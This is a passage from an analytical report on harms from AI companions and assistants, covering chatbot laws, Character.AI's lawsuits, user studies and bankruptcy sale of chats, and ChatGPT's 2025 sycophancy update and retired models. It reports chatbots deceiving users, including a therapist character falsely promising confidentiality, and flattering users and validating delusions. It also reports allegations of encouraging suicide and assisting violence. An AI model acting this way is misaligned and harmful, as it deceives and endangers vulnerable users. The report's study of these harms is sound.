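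All four laws address self-harm and the failure to disclose that a system is AI. The EU AI Act also has a disclosure duty, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) connects the American bills to Senate hearings and other public scrutiny. A death attracts more scrutiny than isolation that grows over years, so the agreement among the laws is not strong evidence that these are the most common harms.

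Only China names emotional dependence as a harm to users of any age. But Just Security points out that the safety assessments providers must file there do not score dependence as a separate category. Regulators may have to infer it from figures such as how long people use a service.

Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225, both effective on 1 January 2027, restrict messages to minors that simulate abandonment, as Just Security reports. The American laws in the table do not name this tactic, but New York's ban on emotional appeals would probably cover it.

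None of the four laws names the guilt some users feel about neglecting an AI companion, or users' grief when a company changes one. China requires notice of a shutdown, but might not require it when a software update changes a companion's personality. The laws also have no category for trusting a fluent but wrong answer, or for harm to a partner or child who loses a compulsive user's attention.

### How definitions decide coverage

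A user may confide in a general-purpose assistant every night, but whether the law treats it as a companion depends on the definition.

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot by what it can do. The system must give human-like responses and be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. ChatGPT fits this definition quite well, and CalMatters (2025) gave it as an example of a product the bill would cover.

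New York's first law defines an AI companion by what the system is designed to do. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), an AI companion simulates a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The definition joins these with "and", so an app that never asked an unprompted question about feelings could fall outside it, however attached its users became. The law also exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The maker of a general-purpose assistant could plausibly claim this exemption.

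The 2026 law closes most of that gap for minors. It covers any generative AI system that people use through ordinary language and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses.

China's draft did not make clear whether it covered only companions or virtually all chatbots, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed that its impact would depend on this. The final Measures added "ongoing" to "emotional interaction" and excluded customer service, work assistants and educational tools, but only if they do not involve such interaction. The exclusion is close to circular because it depends on the same test as coverage, so it does not settle the case of a study assistant that a lonely student talks to every evening. The large companies dealt with the uncertainty by removing custom characters and leaving their general assistants unchanged. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the Measures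 for unclear definitions and for using a single standard to decide who is vulnerable. They would also consider a person's mental condition.

Customer-service bots are mostly exempt, but a friendly one could lose its exemption. SB 243 excludes a bot used "only" for customer service or a few other business purposes. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* gives the example of a hotel concierge bot so likeable that guests keep chatting and perhaps book a longer stay. Under the clearer test in New York's 2026 law, an exempt bot must be unable to respond on other topics. A shop's help bot built on a general-purpose model would fail that test if it also gave advice about a break-up.

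### Whether disclosure works

The main objection to these laws is that telling people a chatbot is not human may not change how they respond to it. One Replika user quoted by Knox and colleagues wrote, "I know this is an AI, a program", and then worried about what would happen to "her" when he could no longer talk to her. This is one anecdote, but participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial also became attached to a chatbot they knew was AI.

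That trial also suggests a problem with when reminders appear. Its daily sessions were far too short to trigger China's two-hour reminder or California's three-hour one, though participants would have seen New York's notice at the start of a conversation. SB 243 might not require any notice to adults on an app openly sold as an AI companion, because a reasonable person would not be misled into thinking it was human.

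The wording of the notice could also matter. Cheng and colleagues argue that a first-person disclaimer may make a chatbot seem more human. New York's first law allows a spoken or written notice and does not require it to be separate from the chatbot's own output, so a companion could apparently deliver it in character.

Disclosure may still be useful. Kirk and colleagues did not compare people who received regular reminders with people who did not, so the size of any effect is unknown. Apart from any effect on attachment, a notice can inform people, especially young children, who may not know what they are talking to. None of the laws relies on disclosure alone. California and New York combine it with crisis referrals, which could help a suicidal user even if the notice has no effect.

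Just Security proposes regulating dependence through product design, as China does. New York's 2026 law takes a similar approach for minors. Design rules are harder to apply than a requirement to display a notice every three hours, which an inspector can easily check. To enforce New York's ban on flattery, the attorney general will have to decide which praise is prohibited. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, which makes it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

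## Applying the taxonomies to Character.AI

Character.AI is an app and website where people chat with invented characters, many of them written by other users. A character's creator gives it a name, a personality and guidelines for its behaviour, and can publish it for anyone to talk to. The characters include romantic partners, mentors, heroes from fiction, celebrities and therapists. Former Google researchers founded the company in 2021, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

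A role-play with one character can run for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange on its servers (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*). Characters can also speak in synthetic voices. According to a court filing by the US Trustee, the Justice Department's bankruptcy office, about 12 million people use the platform each month, typically for two hours a day (summarised in Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). The daily sessions in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial were far shorter, so its results may not hold for such heavy use.

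About 2.1 million of the 21 million American accounts belong to people who registered as minors. The actual number of minors is probably higher, because a child can enter a false age. In 2025 the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with characters.

### Allegations and findings

Much of the evidence of harm on Character.AI consists of allegations. The best-known case, a wrongful-death suit from 2024, alleged that a child's relationship with the company's chatbots exploited him emotionally and sexually, and that the chatbots strengthened his suicidal thoughts and contributed to his suicide, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Court filings in January 2026 showed that Character.AI and Google, which the family had also sued, had agreed to settle this case and several others.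 A settlement ends a case without a ruling on what happened, so these suits did not establish whether a chatbot contributed to a death. The company still faces private suits over suicide and self-harm among children, as well as investigations by American states and foreign regulators, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

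The evidence on sexual role-play with minors is similar. In November 2026, a coalition of attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia said that characters had drawn children and adults into explicit sexual conversations. Several states had already investigated the company and identified "potential" violations of consumer-protection and privacy law, which is a weaker finding than a court ruling that the company broke the law.

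Characters that pose as therapists are better documented, because anyone could open one and record its replies. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) reports that when two consumer groups tested such a character, it told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me". This was false from the start, since the company was storing the conversation. The US Trustee quotes a similar promise in its filing.

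Other characters imitate real people, including celebrities. In 2024, Drew Crecente found a Character.AI chatbot that used the name and yearbook photo of his daughter Jennifer, who had been murdered. The company removed it after the family complained.

### What 1,131 users reported

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of Character.AI's ordinary users. Its lead author, Yutong Zhang of Stanford University, is not the Zhang behind the Replika taxonomy. The team surveyed 1,131 American adults who used the platform, and 237 of them also donated their chats, a total of 4,664 sessions and almost 465,000 messages.

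The researchers measured companionship in three ways and got very different results. Only 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with a chatbot. Of those who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship. That last figure is a high estimate, since one romantic scene in a story would be enough for a conversation to count. Even so, a survey that asked people only for their main reason would miss a lot of companionship.

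People who used chatbots mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing (regression coefficient −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The association was stronger among people who used chatbots intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves. But overall, more intensive use was associated with higher wellbeing, so the amount of use cannot explain the lower wellbeing of companionship users.

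The study does not show that companionship use lowers wellbeing, because the researchers surveyed participants only once and did not assign anyone to use a companion. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship and tended to have lower wellbeing. The wellbeing questionnaire asked about loneliness, social support and belonging, so someone who came to Character.AI because they were lonely would have started with a low score. The most serious allegations involve minors, whom the study excluded.

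A follow-up, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), addresses part of this problem. It surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. After controlling for initial wellbeing and later chatbot use, it found no significant direct association between companionship use at the start and wellbeing a year later. It did find small indirect associations. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to continue, and intensive users a year later spent less time with other people in person, which was associated with lower wellbeing.

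This is consistent with chatbots displacing human company, but there are other explanations. The second survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing at the same time, so some participants may have lost touch with friends before turning to a chatbot. Almost two-thirds of the original participants did not take part again. The indirect associations were tiny, at −0.02 or −0.03 on a standardised scale.

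### Bankruptcy and the sale of the chats

Character Technologies, the company that runs Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code lets a company keep operating while a court supervises the settlement of its debts, sometimes through a sale of the business. The assets for sale included users' private conversations.

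The court ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman to advise it on any sale of user data, and the role went to Lucy Thompson, a data-privacy specialist, according to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026), an announcement by Oregon's Department of Justice. In mid-November Character.AI chose an opening bid of $10 million in cash from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. The firm had been registered in Delaware only a day earlier, and Character.AI asked the court to keep the identity of the firm's financial backer confidential, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). The contract depended on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without further consent from users, according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026).

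The 42 attorneys general filed their objection in late November. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) sets out their main points:

- The buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour requests to delete data.
- It could resell the data or pass it to a related company without telling users.
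- The company's own privacy policy had told users that it did not sell personal information for money.
- The chats cover subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. Each is linked to the user's profile and IP address, and to a risk score if the company had flagged the user.

The company had scored its users' risk, and the scores were for sale with the rest of its data. Nguyen and colleagues recommend caution about monitoring users for overreliance because a company could misuse the results, which makes the scores a particularly awkward asset to sell.

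On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash portion was $24.7 million, according to The News International. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. In its statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that it is selling to a data buyer. It says that chats will move with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts, but that the accounts and data of users under 18 will not move. Both deals need court approval, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December 2026.

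Excluding minors' accounts answers only part of the objection, because the attorneys general also wanted to protect chats that users wrote as minors. A 19-year-old's account might contain conversations from age 15, and the company's statement does not clearly exclude them. The exclusion also does not protect a child who registered as an adult, unless the company has worked out the child's real age.

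### How the harms fit the five taxonomies

The table shows whether five of the taxonomies described earlier cover each of these harms. "Yes" means the taxonomy has a category that identifies the harm. "In part" means a coder could fit the harm into a category, but someone reading the results would not know the harm was there. The entries are judgements, and other readers might change several of them.

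| Documented or alleged harm | Weidinger (2023) | Akbulut | Zhang (Replika) | Díaz | Freire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement of suicide or self-harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sexual role-play with a minor | In part | No | Yes | No | No |
| Characters posing as therapists | In part | Yes | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Dependence and loss of human company | Yes | Yes | In part | In part | Yes |
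| Imitation of a real person without consent | Yes | No | No | In part | No |
| Sale of intimate chats | In part | Yes | No | No | In part |

Each of the six harms has a "yes" for at least one list, so a company that used all five lists would have had some warning of each. No single list covers all six. Díaz's covers the least, which is unsurprising because it is based on what technology workers said about their jobs, not on what users of AI companions said.

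The taxonomies cover sexual role-play with minors less well than any other harm to users. Only Zhang's taxonomy lists sexual misconduct, and it does not separate children from adults. A coder would put an explicit scene with a 13-year-old in the same category as an unwanted advance to a 40-year-old man. None of the five taxonomies includes a field for the user's age, though an incident form could record it separately.

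Akbulut's list is the most useful for identifying design features. It includes memory, a human-like voice and statements of friendship, all of which a developer could change. It omits posing as an expert, which was in Abercrombie's earlier list and matters most for therapist characters. It also omits role-play, which complicates the other features. If a general-purpose assistant claims to be a licensed therapist, the claim is false, but the same claim from a character may be part of a story, and a distressed user may not know whether it is fiction.

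Some of the people harmed never used Character.AI. They include parents whose children died, people whom characters imitate, and relatives like Crecente. Weidinger's taxonomy can include some of them, and Díaz and colleagues include indirect contact with a system. Zhang's 13 behaviours describe what a chatbot does to the person talking to it, so a parent would appear only if the child had mentioned them in the chat.

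None of the five taxonomies can show how common these harms are on Character.AI. Zhang's figures come closest, but they describe Replika screenshots, and self-harm and suicide have the smallest share of the 13 behaviours. A company that set its priorities by those shares would put minor factual errors ahead of suicide. Freire and colleagues warn against reading their own list this way, and the warning applies here too.

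### When another user wrote the character

Zhang's taxonomy classifies a harmful exchange by whether the user or the chatbot started it. On Character.AI there is often a third party, the author of the character. Suppose someone publishes a jealous boyfriend character, and another user says goodnight to it and gets a threat in reply. Zhang's taxonomy would classify the chatbot as the perpetrator. That is correct for the exchange, but it leaves out the author who wrote the character to be jealous and the company whose model produced the threat.

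The other taxonomies do little better. Weidinger's category of malicious use would fit a character's author who wanted to hurt people, but not a teenager who enjoys melodrama. Freire and colleagues list misplaced blame as a concern, which is a reason not to blame the software but doesn't help divide responsibility between the character's author and the company. Hutiri's taxonomy of speech generators handles this better because it records who created a system separately from who deployed it. A taxonomy for Character.AI could also record who wrote the character.

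The author's role does little to excuse the company. A character's author writes its description, but the company controls the model, the safety filters and who may use the service. When the company stopped open-ended chat for under-18s, the change applied to every character, which no author could have done.

The study of goodbyes described earlier could not separate the effect of Character.AI's model from that of characters written to be clingy. To measure how much a character's author contributes, researchers could run the same characters on a different model, and then run Character.AI's model with a neutral description. If the clinginess disappeared in the second test, the character descriptions would be mainly responsible, and the company could concentrate on checking them before publication.

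### The people imitated

Most of these taxonomies focus on users, but some also cover the people a character imitates. Weidinger's 2023 taxonomy includes the use of a person's identity or likeness without consent, so it covers an unauthorised celebrity character. Hutiri's taxonomy, which is not in the table, goes further by treating the person being imitated as one of four kinds of people exposed to a system.

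Neither taxonomy was designed for a character that people can talk to for months. A criminal usually chooses the words a cloned voice speaks, whereas a character generates new statements in every conversation. One user might ask for cooking tips while another starts a sexual role-play. The person imitated cannot see either conversation and may never learn about it. An incident database would probably miss both, since nobody who knew about them would have a reason to report them.

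Crecente's case is harder still because his daughter could not consent or complain, and the person distressed was her father, who was neither the user nor the person imitated. A category for the misuse of someone's likeness would cover what was done to her memory but not his distress. Users may also want characters that imitate the dead. Some of the people who lost access to custom characters in China in 2026 were mourning relatives they had recreated, so a ban on such characters would protect some families and distress others.

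Díaz's category of believable content applies only if somebody mistakes the character for the real person. Many users of a celebrity character know that it is invented. The celebrity may still object that a company is making money from an imitation of them, as the voice actors in Hutiri's study did.

### Intimate chats as an asset in bankruptcy

Akbulut and colleagues anticipated much of this harm in their category for loss of privacy. They were thinking of leaks and blackmail, but a bankruptcy sale can cause the same harm without either. A bankrupt company is supposed to raise money from its assets, and years of private conversations may be among the most valuable.

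Freire warns that a friendly persona can draw attention away from data collection, which is how such an archive comes about, but does not cover what happens when the collector runs out of money. Zhang's category for privacy violations covers the chatbot's own behaviour, such as claiming to have used a hidden camera. Weidinger's covers leaks of private data, which do not quite include a supervised sale.

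The distinction between a company's conduct and a chatbot's output also matters for the promise of confidentiality. A coder could mark the therapist character's promise as misinformation, the same category as a reply that confuses two sports. But people may have disclosed things because of the promise, and the company could then offer those disclosures for sale. The harm depends on both the human-like reply and the later sale, and none of the five taxonomies provides a way to connect the two.

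Knox and colleagues discuss privacy only where it interacts with companionship, and bankruptcy is one such case. They count losing a companion through a shutdown as a potential harm. Deleting every chat would protect users from a new owner, but it would also erase the shared history that makes a companion familiar. Transferring the chats preserves that history but exposes it to the new owner. The company presents the transfer as a benefit to users, and it may well be one for someone attached to a character.

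Asking each user for consent would resolve much of this conflict. Those who wanted to keep a companion could agree to the transfer, and the company could delete everyone else's chats. But some users would never answer, and a smaller archive might sell for less, which would hurt the company's creditors.

Deleting chats may not be enough if the company has already trained its models on them. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale of the data and models until it knows how the company built the models, because the company may have had no legal right to some of the data. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America has warned that advertising firms and data brokers could exploit the chats, and that it cites the possibility of model deletion. Destroying a model would be a stronger remedy than deleting its training data, since a model can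 retain some of what it learned. It could also change or end every character that runs on the model, and users who had done nothing wrong would lose companions they had known for years.

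## Applying the taxonomies to ChatGPT

People on Character.AI choose a character to talk to, but OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general-purpose assistant. Many ChatGPT users only want help with an email or some code, and can end up with a companion they never looked for. More than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

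### How an assistant becomes a companion

In 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that people could talk to aloud. The *GPT-4o System Card*, OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes early testers who seemed to be forming a bond with it, including one who spoke of their "last day together". Such remarks appeared benign to OpenAI, but it wanted to study the effects over longer periods. It also noted that people who form a relationship with an AI system might need less human company, which could help lonely people but affect healthy relationships.

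Memory lets ChatGPT use details from earlier chats. OpenAI warned that memory, combined with the ability to complete tasks, could make people over-reliant or dependent. However, memory had little effect in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial.

Users can also choose a base style for ChatGPT, such as "Friendly", and adjust its warmth and enthusiasm (OpenAI, 2026). Akbulut and colleagues discuss human-like features mainly as developers' choices, but ChatGPT's users make some of these choices themselves. A lonely user can increase ChatGPT's warmth, a trait that increased attachment in Kirk's trial.

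Agreeable replies are harder to notice than a voice. If ChatGPT praises someone's plan to quit their job, that person has a reason to bring it their next plan too. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had seen less of a year earlier.

### The update of April 2025

OpenAI published that post because the version of GPT-4o it rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025 flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

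The cause was probably in the fine-tuning, during which OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this signal could reward agreement. OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, memory made the effects of sycophancy worse.

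Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI's research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process. The company launched the update based on the users' reaction, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

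The episode supports Maeda and Buening's point that relational harms can come from a company's ordinary efforts to give users what they like. It is much weaker evidence that the update hurt people, because OpenAI did not report how many users acted on bad advice in those few days. The episode also had little to do with ChatGPT's more obvious human-like features, since the update did not change its name or voice.

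### The four-week trial and newer research

Researchers at MIT's Media Lab and OpenAI ran a randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. They assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They then measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

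Voice users at first appeared less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text users. These advantages shrank among heavy users, especially those with the neutral voice. Personal conversations were linked to slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones, but tended to produce less dependence. Among heavy users, non-personal conversations were linked to more dependence.

People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more dependent on it, and socialized less with other people. The researchers did not assign how much each person used it, so lonely people may have used it more. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT left people lonelier than they would have been without it.

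The trial gives little support to the system card's concern that a human-like voice would encourage attachment. If the result for non-personal conversations holds up, the companion taxonomies might miss dependence in someone who asks for help with spreadsheets all day, because they cover dependence mostly in conversations about love, friendship and distress.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial together with an automated analysis of over 3 million ChatGPT conversations and a survey of over 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues, and an average across a thousand volunteers could easily hide the effects on people like them.

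Newer studies have mixed results, and several concern companion chatbots rather than ChatGPT. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial of Replika ended, the word games given to the control group had proved more habit-forming than the companion. beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* covers a study that compared a supportive chatbot with a random human peer. Petrova's *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties* (2026) describes a study that linked such chatbots to better mental health but weaker relationships with people.

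In October 2026 the news site Futurism published *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), which said that chatbots "appear to be causing serious psychological harms". The article is about a paper by Novelli and colleagues, who argue from existing research that training rewards replies that seem warm and empathic, and that too much validation then strengthens a user's mistaken beliefs. OpenAI's account of the April update fits the first half of this argument quite well. The paper adds no new evidence of how often chatbots cause such harm, or of whether they cause it.

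### The lawsuits

In November 2025 two American legal groups filed seven suits in California on behalf of teenagers and adults, with claims that included wrongful death and assisted suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). A court later coordinated some of the mental health cases into one proceeding.

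In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, over alleged safety risks of ChatGPT. The same month, New York's attorney general, on behalf of a coalition of 42 states, subpoenaed the company for information about sycophancy, methods of keeping users engaged, and the treatment of minors and older people (eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* lists the demands).

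On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer. They also allege that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, coached people towards suicide and helped users plan violent attacks, and that OpenAI misled consumers about these risks. The states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026).

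Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states behind the eight suits coordinated their action, share the same lawyers and use long identical passages. The suits are therefore not eight independent investigations that reached the same result, and the states still have to prove their allegations.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", such as parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It also said it would work with states on industry-wide policies, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Most of this reply concerns children, and OpenAI does not explain in it how it would protect an adult with delusions, whom parental controls cannot help. In an earlier statement about the private suits, OpenAI asked people to reserve judgement,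 saying that initial filings often leave out relevant facts.

### How the harms fit the five taxonomies

The first four harms in the table come from the states' allegations. The other two, emotional dependence and grief over the loss of a model, come from research and users' reports. The entries are judgements and have the same meanings as in the Character.AI table.

| Documented or alleged harm | Weidinger (2023) | Akbulut | Zhang (Replika) | Díaz | Freire |
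|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement of suicide or self-harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reinforced delusions | In part | In part | In part | No | In part |
| Dangerous medical advice | In part | Yes | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Help with planning violence | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Emotional dependence and loss of human company | Yes | Yes | In part | In part | Yes |
| Grief when a model changes or disappears | No | In part | No | No | In part |

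At least one taxonomy had a "yes" for each Character.AI harm, but none has a "yes" for reinforced delusions or grief in the ChatGPT cases. Díaz's list covers medical advice better than the other harms because technology workers worried about fluent answers that turn out to be wrong. Akbulut's and Freire's lists don't cover help with violence, which is reasonable because a search engine with no human-like features could give the same help.

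### Delusions that build up over long chats

Suppose a user writes that neighbours may be watching the house, and ChatGPT replies that the suspicion makes sense. The user's next message treats the suspicion as confirmed. A language model generates each reply from the conversation so far, so its earlier agreement becomes part of the input for the next reply. After a hundred messages, the user and ChatGPT may have built up a detailed conspiracy theory without any single reply looking alarming.

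A coder could classify individual replies in such a chat. In Zhang's taxonomy, ChatGPT would be an enabler, because the user introduced the false belief and the chatbot approved of it. Weidinger's misinformation category covers the belief itself, and Freire and colleagues list sycophancy. But none of these categories covers the belief growing stronger over weeks, or the user no longer sleeping. Xu and colleagues' framework, which is not in the table, comes closest with its "cognitive" situation, where the chatbot's agreement seems to confirm a false belief.

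Causes are also hard to establish. A person in a manic episode may write to ChatGPT for ten hours because of the mania, so a very long chat can be a symptom as well as a cause. A researcher would need to know what the person believed before the conversation, and chat records rarely show this.

In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said its safeguards can fall short in long conversations. By October 2025 it was training its models to respond calmly to delusions without affirming them. In May 2026 it described a further measure in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, called "safety summaries". These are short notes that a separate model writes about warning signs in earlier chats, and ChatGPT uses them for a limited time if a serious safety concern arises.

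In OpenAI's tests, safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The company gave no starting rates, so readers cannot work out how often ChatGPT still fails. The work covers only self-harm and harm to others, so it apparently excludes users who have come to believe in a conspiracy but have threatened nobody, and users who have become emotionally dependent.

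For minors in New York, the summaries could conflict with the limits on memory in the state's 2026 law.

### Grief after the loss of a model

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored the older model for paying subscribers after they objected. Some had told the company that they preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and explained that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

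More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save GPT-4o. Small (2026), in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*, recounts that one woman told the BBC she was in tears over the "death" of Barry, her AI husband. GPT-4o remained available to outside software, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, describes other users making their own versions to replace it before the deadline.

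OpenAI had drawn on users' complaints to make GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personable. But it retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Anyone who had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 in February lost a second model within a month.

Akbulut's category of violated expectations covers part of this, because it includes users who feel betrayed when a system turns cold, but it fits a change of personality better than a complete withdrawal. Freire and colleagues would presumably put the grief under over-attachment, which describes the user's state but not OpenAI's decision. Knox and colleagues, whose taxonomy is not in the table, have a category for a product's shutdown. They wrote it for companions, but it applies equally well to an assistant.

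Continuing to offer GPT-4o would also have carried risks, since several wrongful-death suits name the model. A company that recorded only what its chatbots write would count the retirement as a pure improvement, because it removed a more sycophantic model, while recording only users' distress might lead a company never to retire a dangerous model. An incident form could record both, along with how much notice users received. OpenAI gave fifteen days' notice in 2026, but nobody appears to have tested whether longer notice or a more gradual retirement makes the loss easier.

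### Small shares of a very large number

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated what share of its users show signs of serious trouble in a given week (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). The last column of the table below applies these shares to the 900 million weekly users OpenAI reported four months later, which assumes the shares did not change.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 900 million |
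|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 630,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.35 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.35 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows do not add up to a total. OpenAI describes such conversations as extremely rare, while TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) put the headcount in its title. Both descriptions are accurate, but the share is more useful for comparing products and the headcount for judging how many people might need help. For example, 1.35 million people would be more than one in nine of Character.AI's about 12 million monthly users.

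The estimates could be far off. OpenAI explains that a system for detecting rare conversations has to accept some false alarms. If the system wrongly flagged one in a thousand unaffected users, those errors alone would add up to about 0.1% of users, more than the whole estimate for psychosis and mania. The estimates could also be too low, because people do not always write about their plans or feelings.

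These figures are not estimates of harm caused by ChatGPT either, because among 900 million people, many would be suicidal even if ChatGPT did not exist, and some of them may have found help through it. The figure for attachment comes closer to measuring a harm of human-like design, because OpenAI looked for signs such as attachment that displaces a user's relationships or obligations. It is still not comparable with Nguyen and colleagues' figure of 63%, which included ordinary behaviour by people who had chosen a companion app.

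None of the five taxonomies accounts for the number of people exposed to a harm. Reinforced delusions would get the same entry whether a product had a thousand users or a billion. The omission matters more for ChatGPT than for a small companion app, because one change to ChatGPT's default model reaches nearly all of its users. An update that increased attachment in only 0.01% of 900 million users would affect 90,000 people.

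### Human-like design, sycophancy or failed safeguards

The states' allegations combine three explanations for harm: human-like design (ChatGPT's simulated compassion), sycophancy (its agreeableness), and a failure of safeguards (its alleged help with suicide or violence). A developer needs to separate them because the remedies differ, and can do this by asking, for each cause, whether the harm would remain without it.

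Failed safeguards best explain cases where ChatGPT helps a user plan violence. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse such requests, and a terse program with no personality could supply the same plan. Cases where ChatGPT encourages suicide are similar, although its warmth and agreement may matter earlier, when a user decides to confide in it rather than in a relative.

Sycophancy probably explains reinforced delusions better than human-like design does. A chatbot that replies "Yes, they are watching you" would confirm a paranoid belief even in impersonal prose. The two causes overlap, however, because AnthroBench counts validating a user's feelings and opinions as a human-like behaviour. Researchers could separate them by comparing how people respond to a warm chatbot that disagrees when it should and a cold one that always agrees, though it would be unethical to test these on people with delusions.

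None of the three explains dangerous medical advice very well. The model may be wrong, and the user may trust it because it usually seems knowledgeable, which would fit Colombatto and colleagues' results. Sycophancy could make this worse when a user hopes to hear that a lump is harmless.

The evidence that human-like design causes harm is strongest for emotional dependence, and it comes mainly from Kirk's trial. Users' grief over GPT-4o depended on their emotional attachment to it, although the immediate cause was OpenAI's decision to withdraw the model, and no safeguard failed. Users praised the model's warmth while critics complained of its flattery, and they may have been describing the same replies.

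OpenAI's remedy for emotional reliance leaves much of the human-like design in place. In October 2025, it reported that its updated model gave about 80% fewer replies that it considers undesirable in this area. In its example, a user says they prefer talking to AI over people. ChatGPT encourages the user to seek human company too, but it begins by calling the remark kind and adds, "I'm really glad you enjoy talking with me."

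## Applying the taxonomies to talking toys

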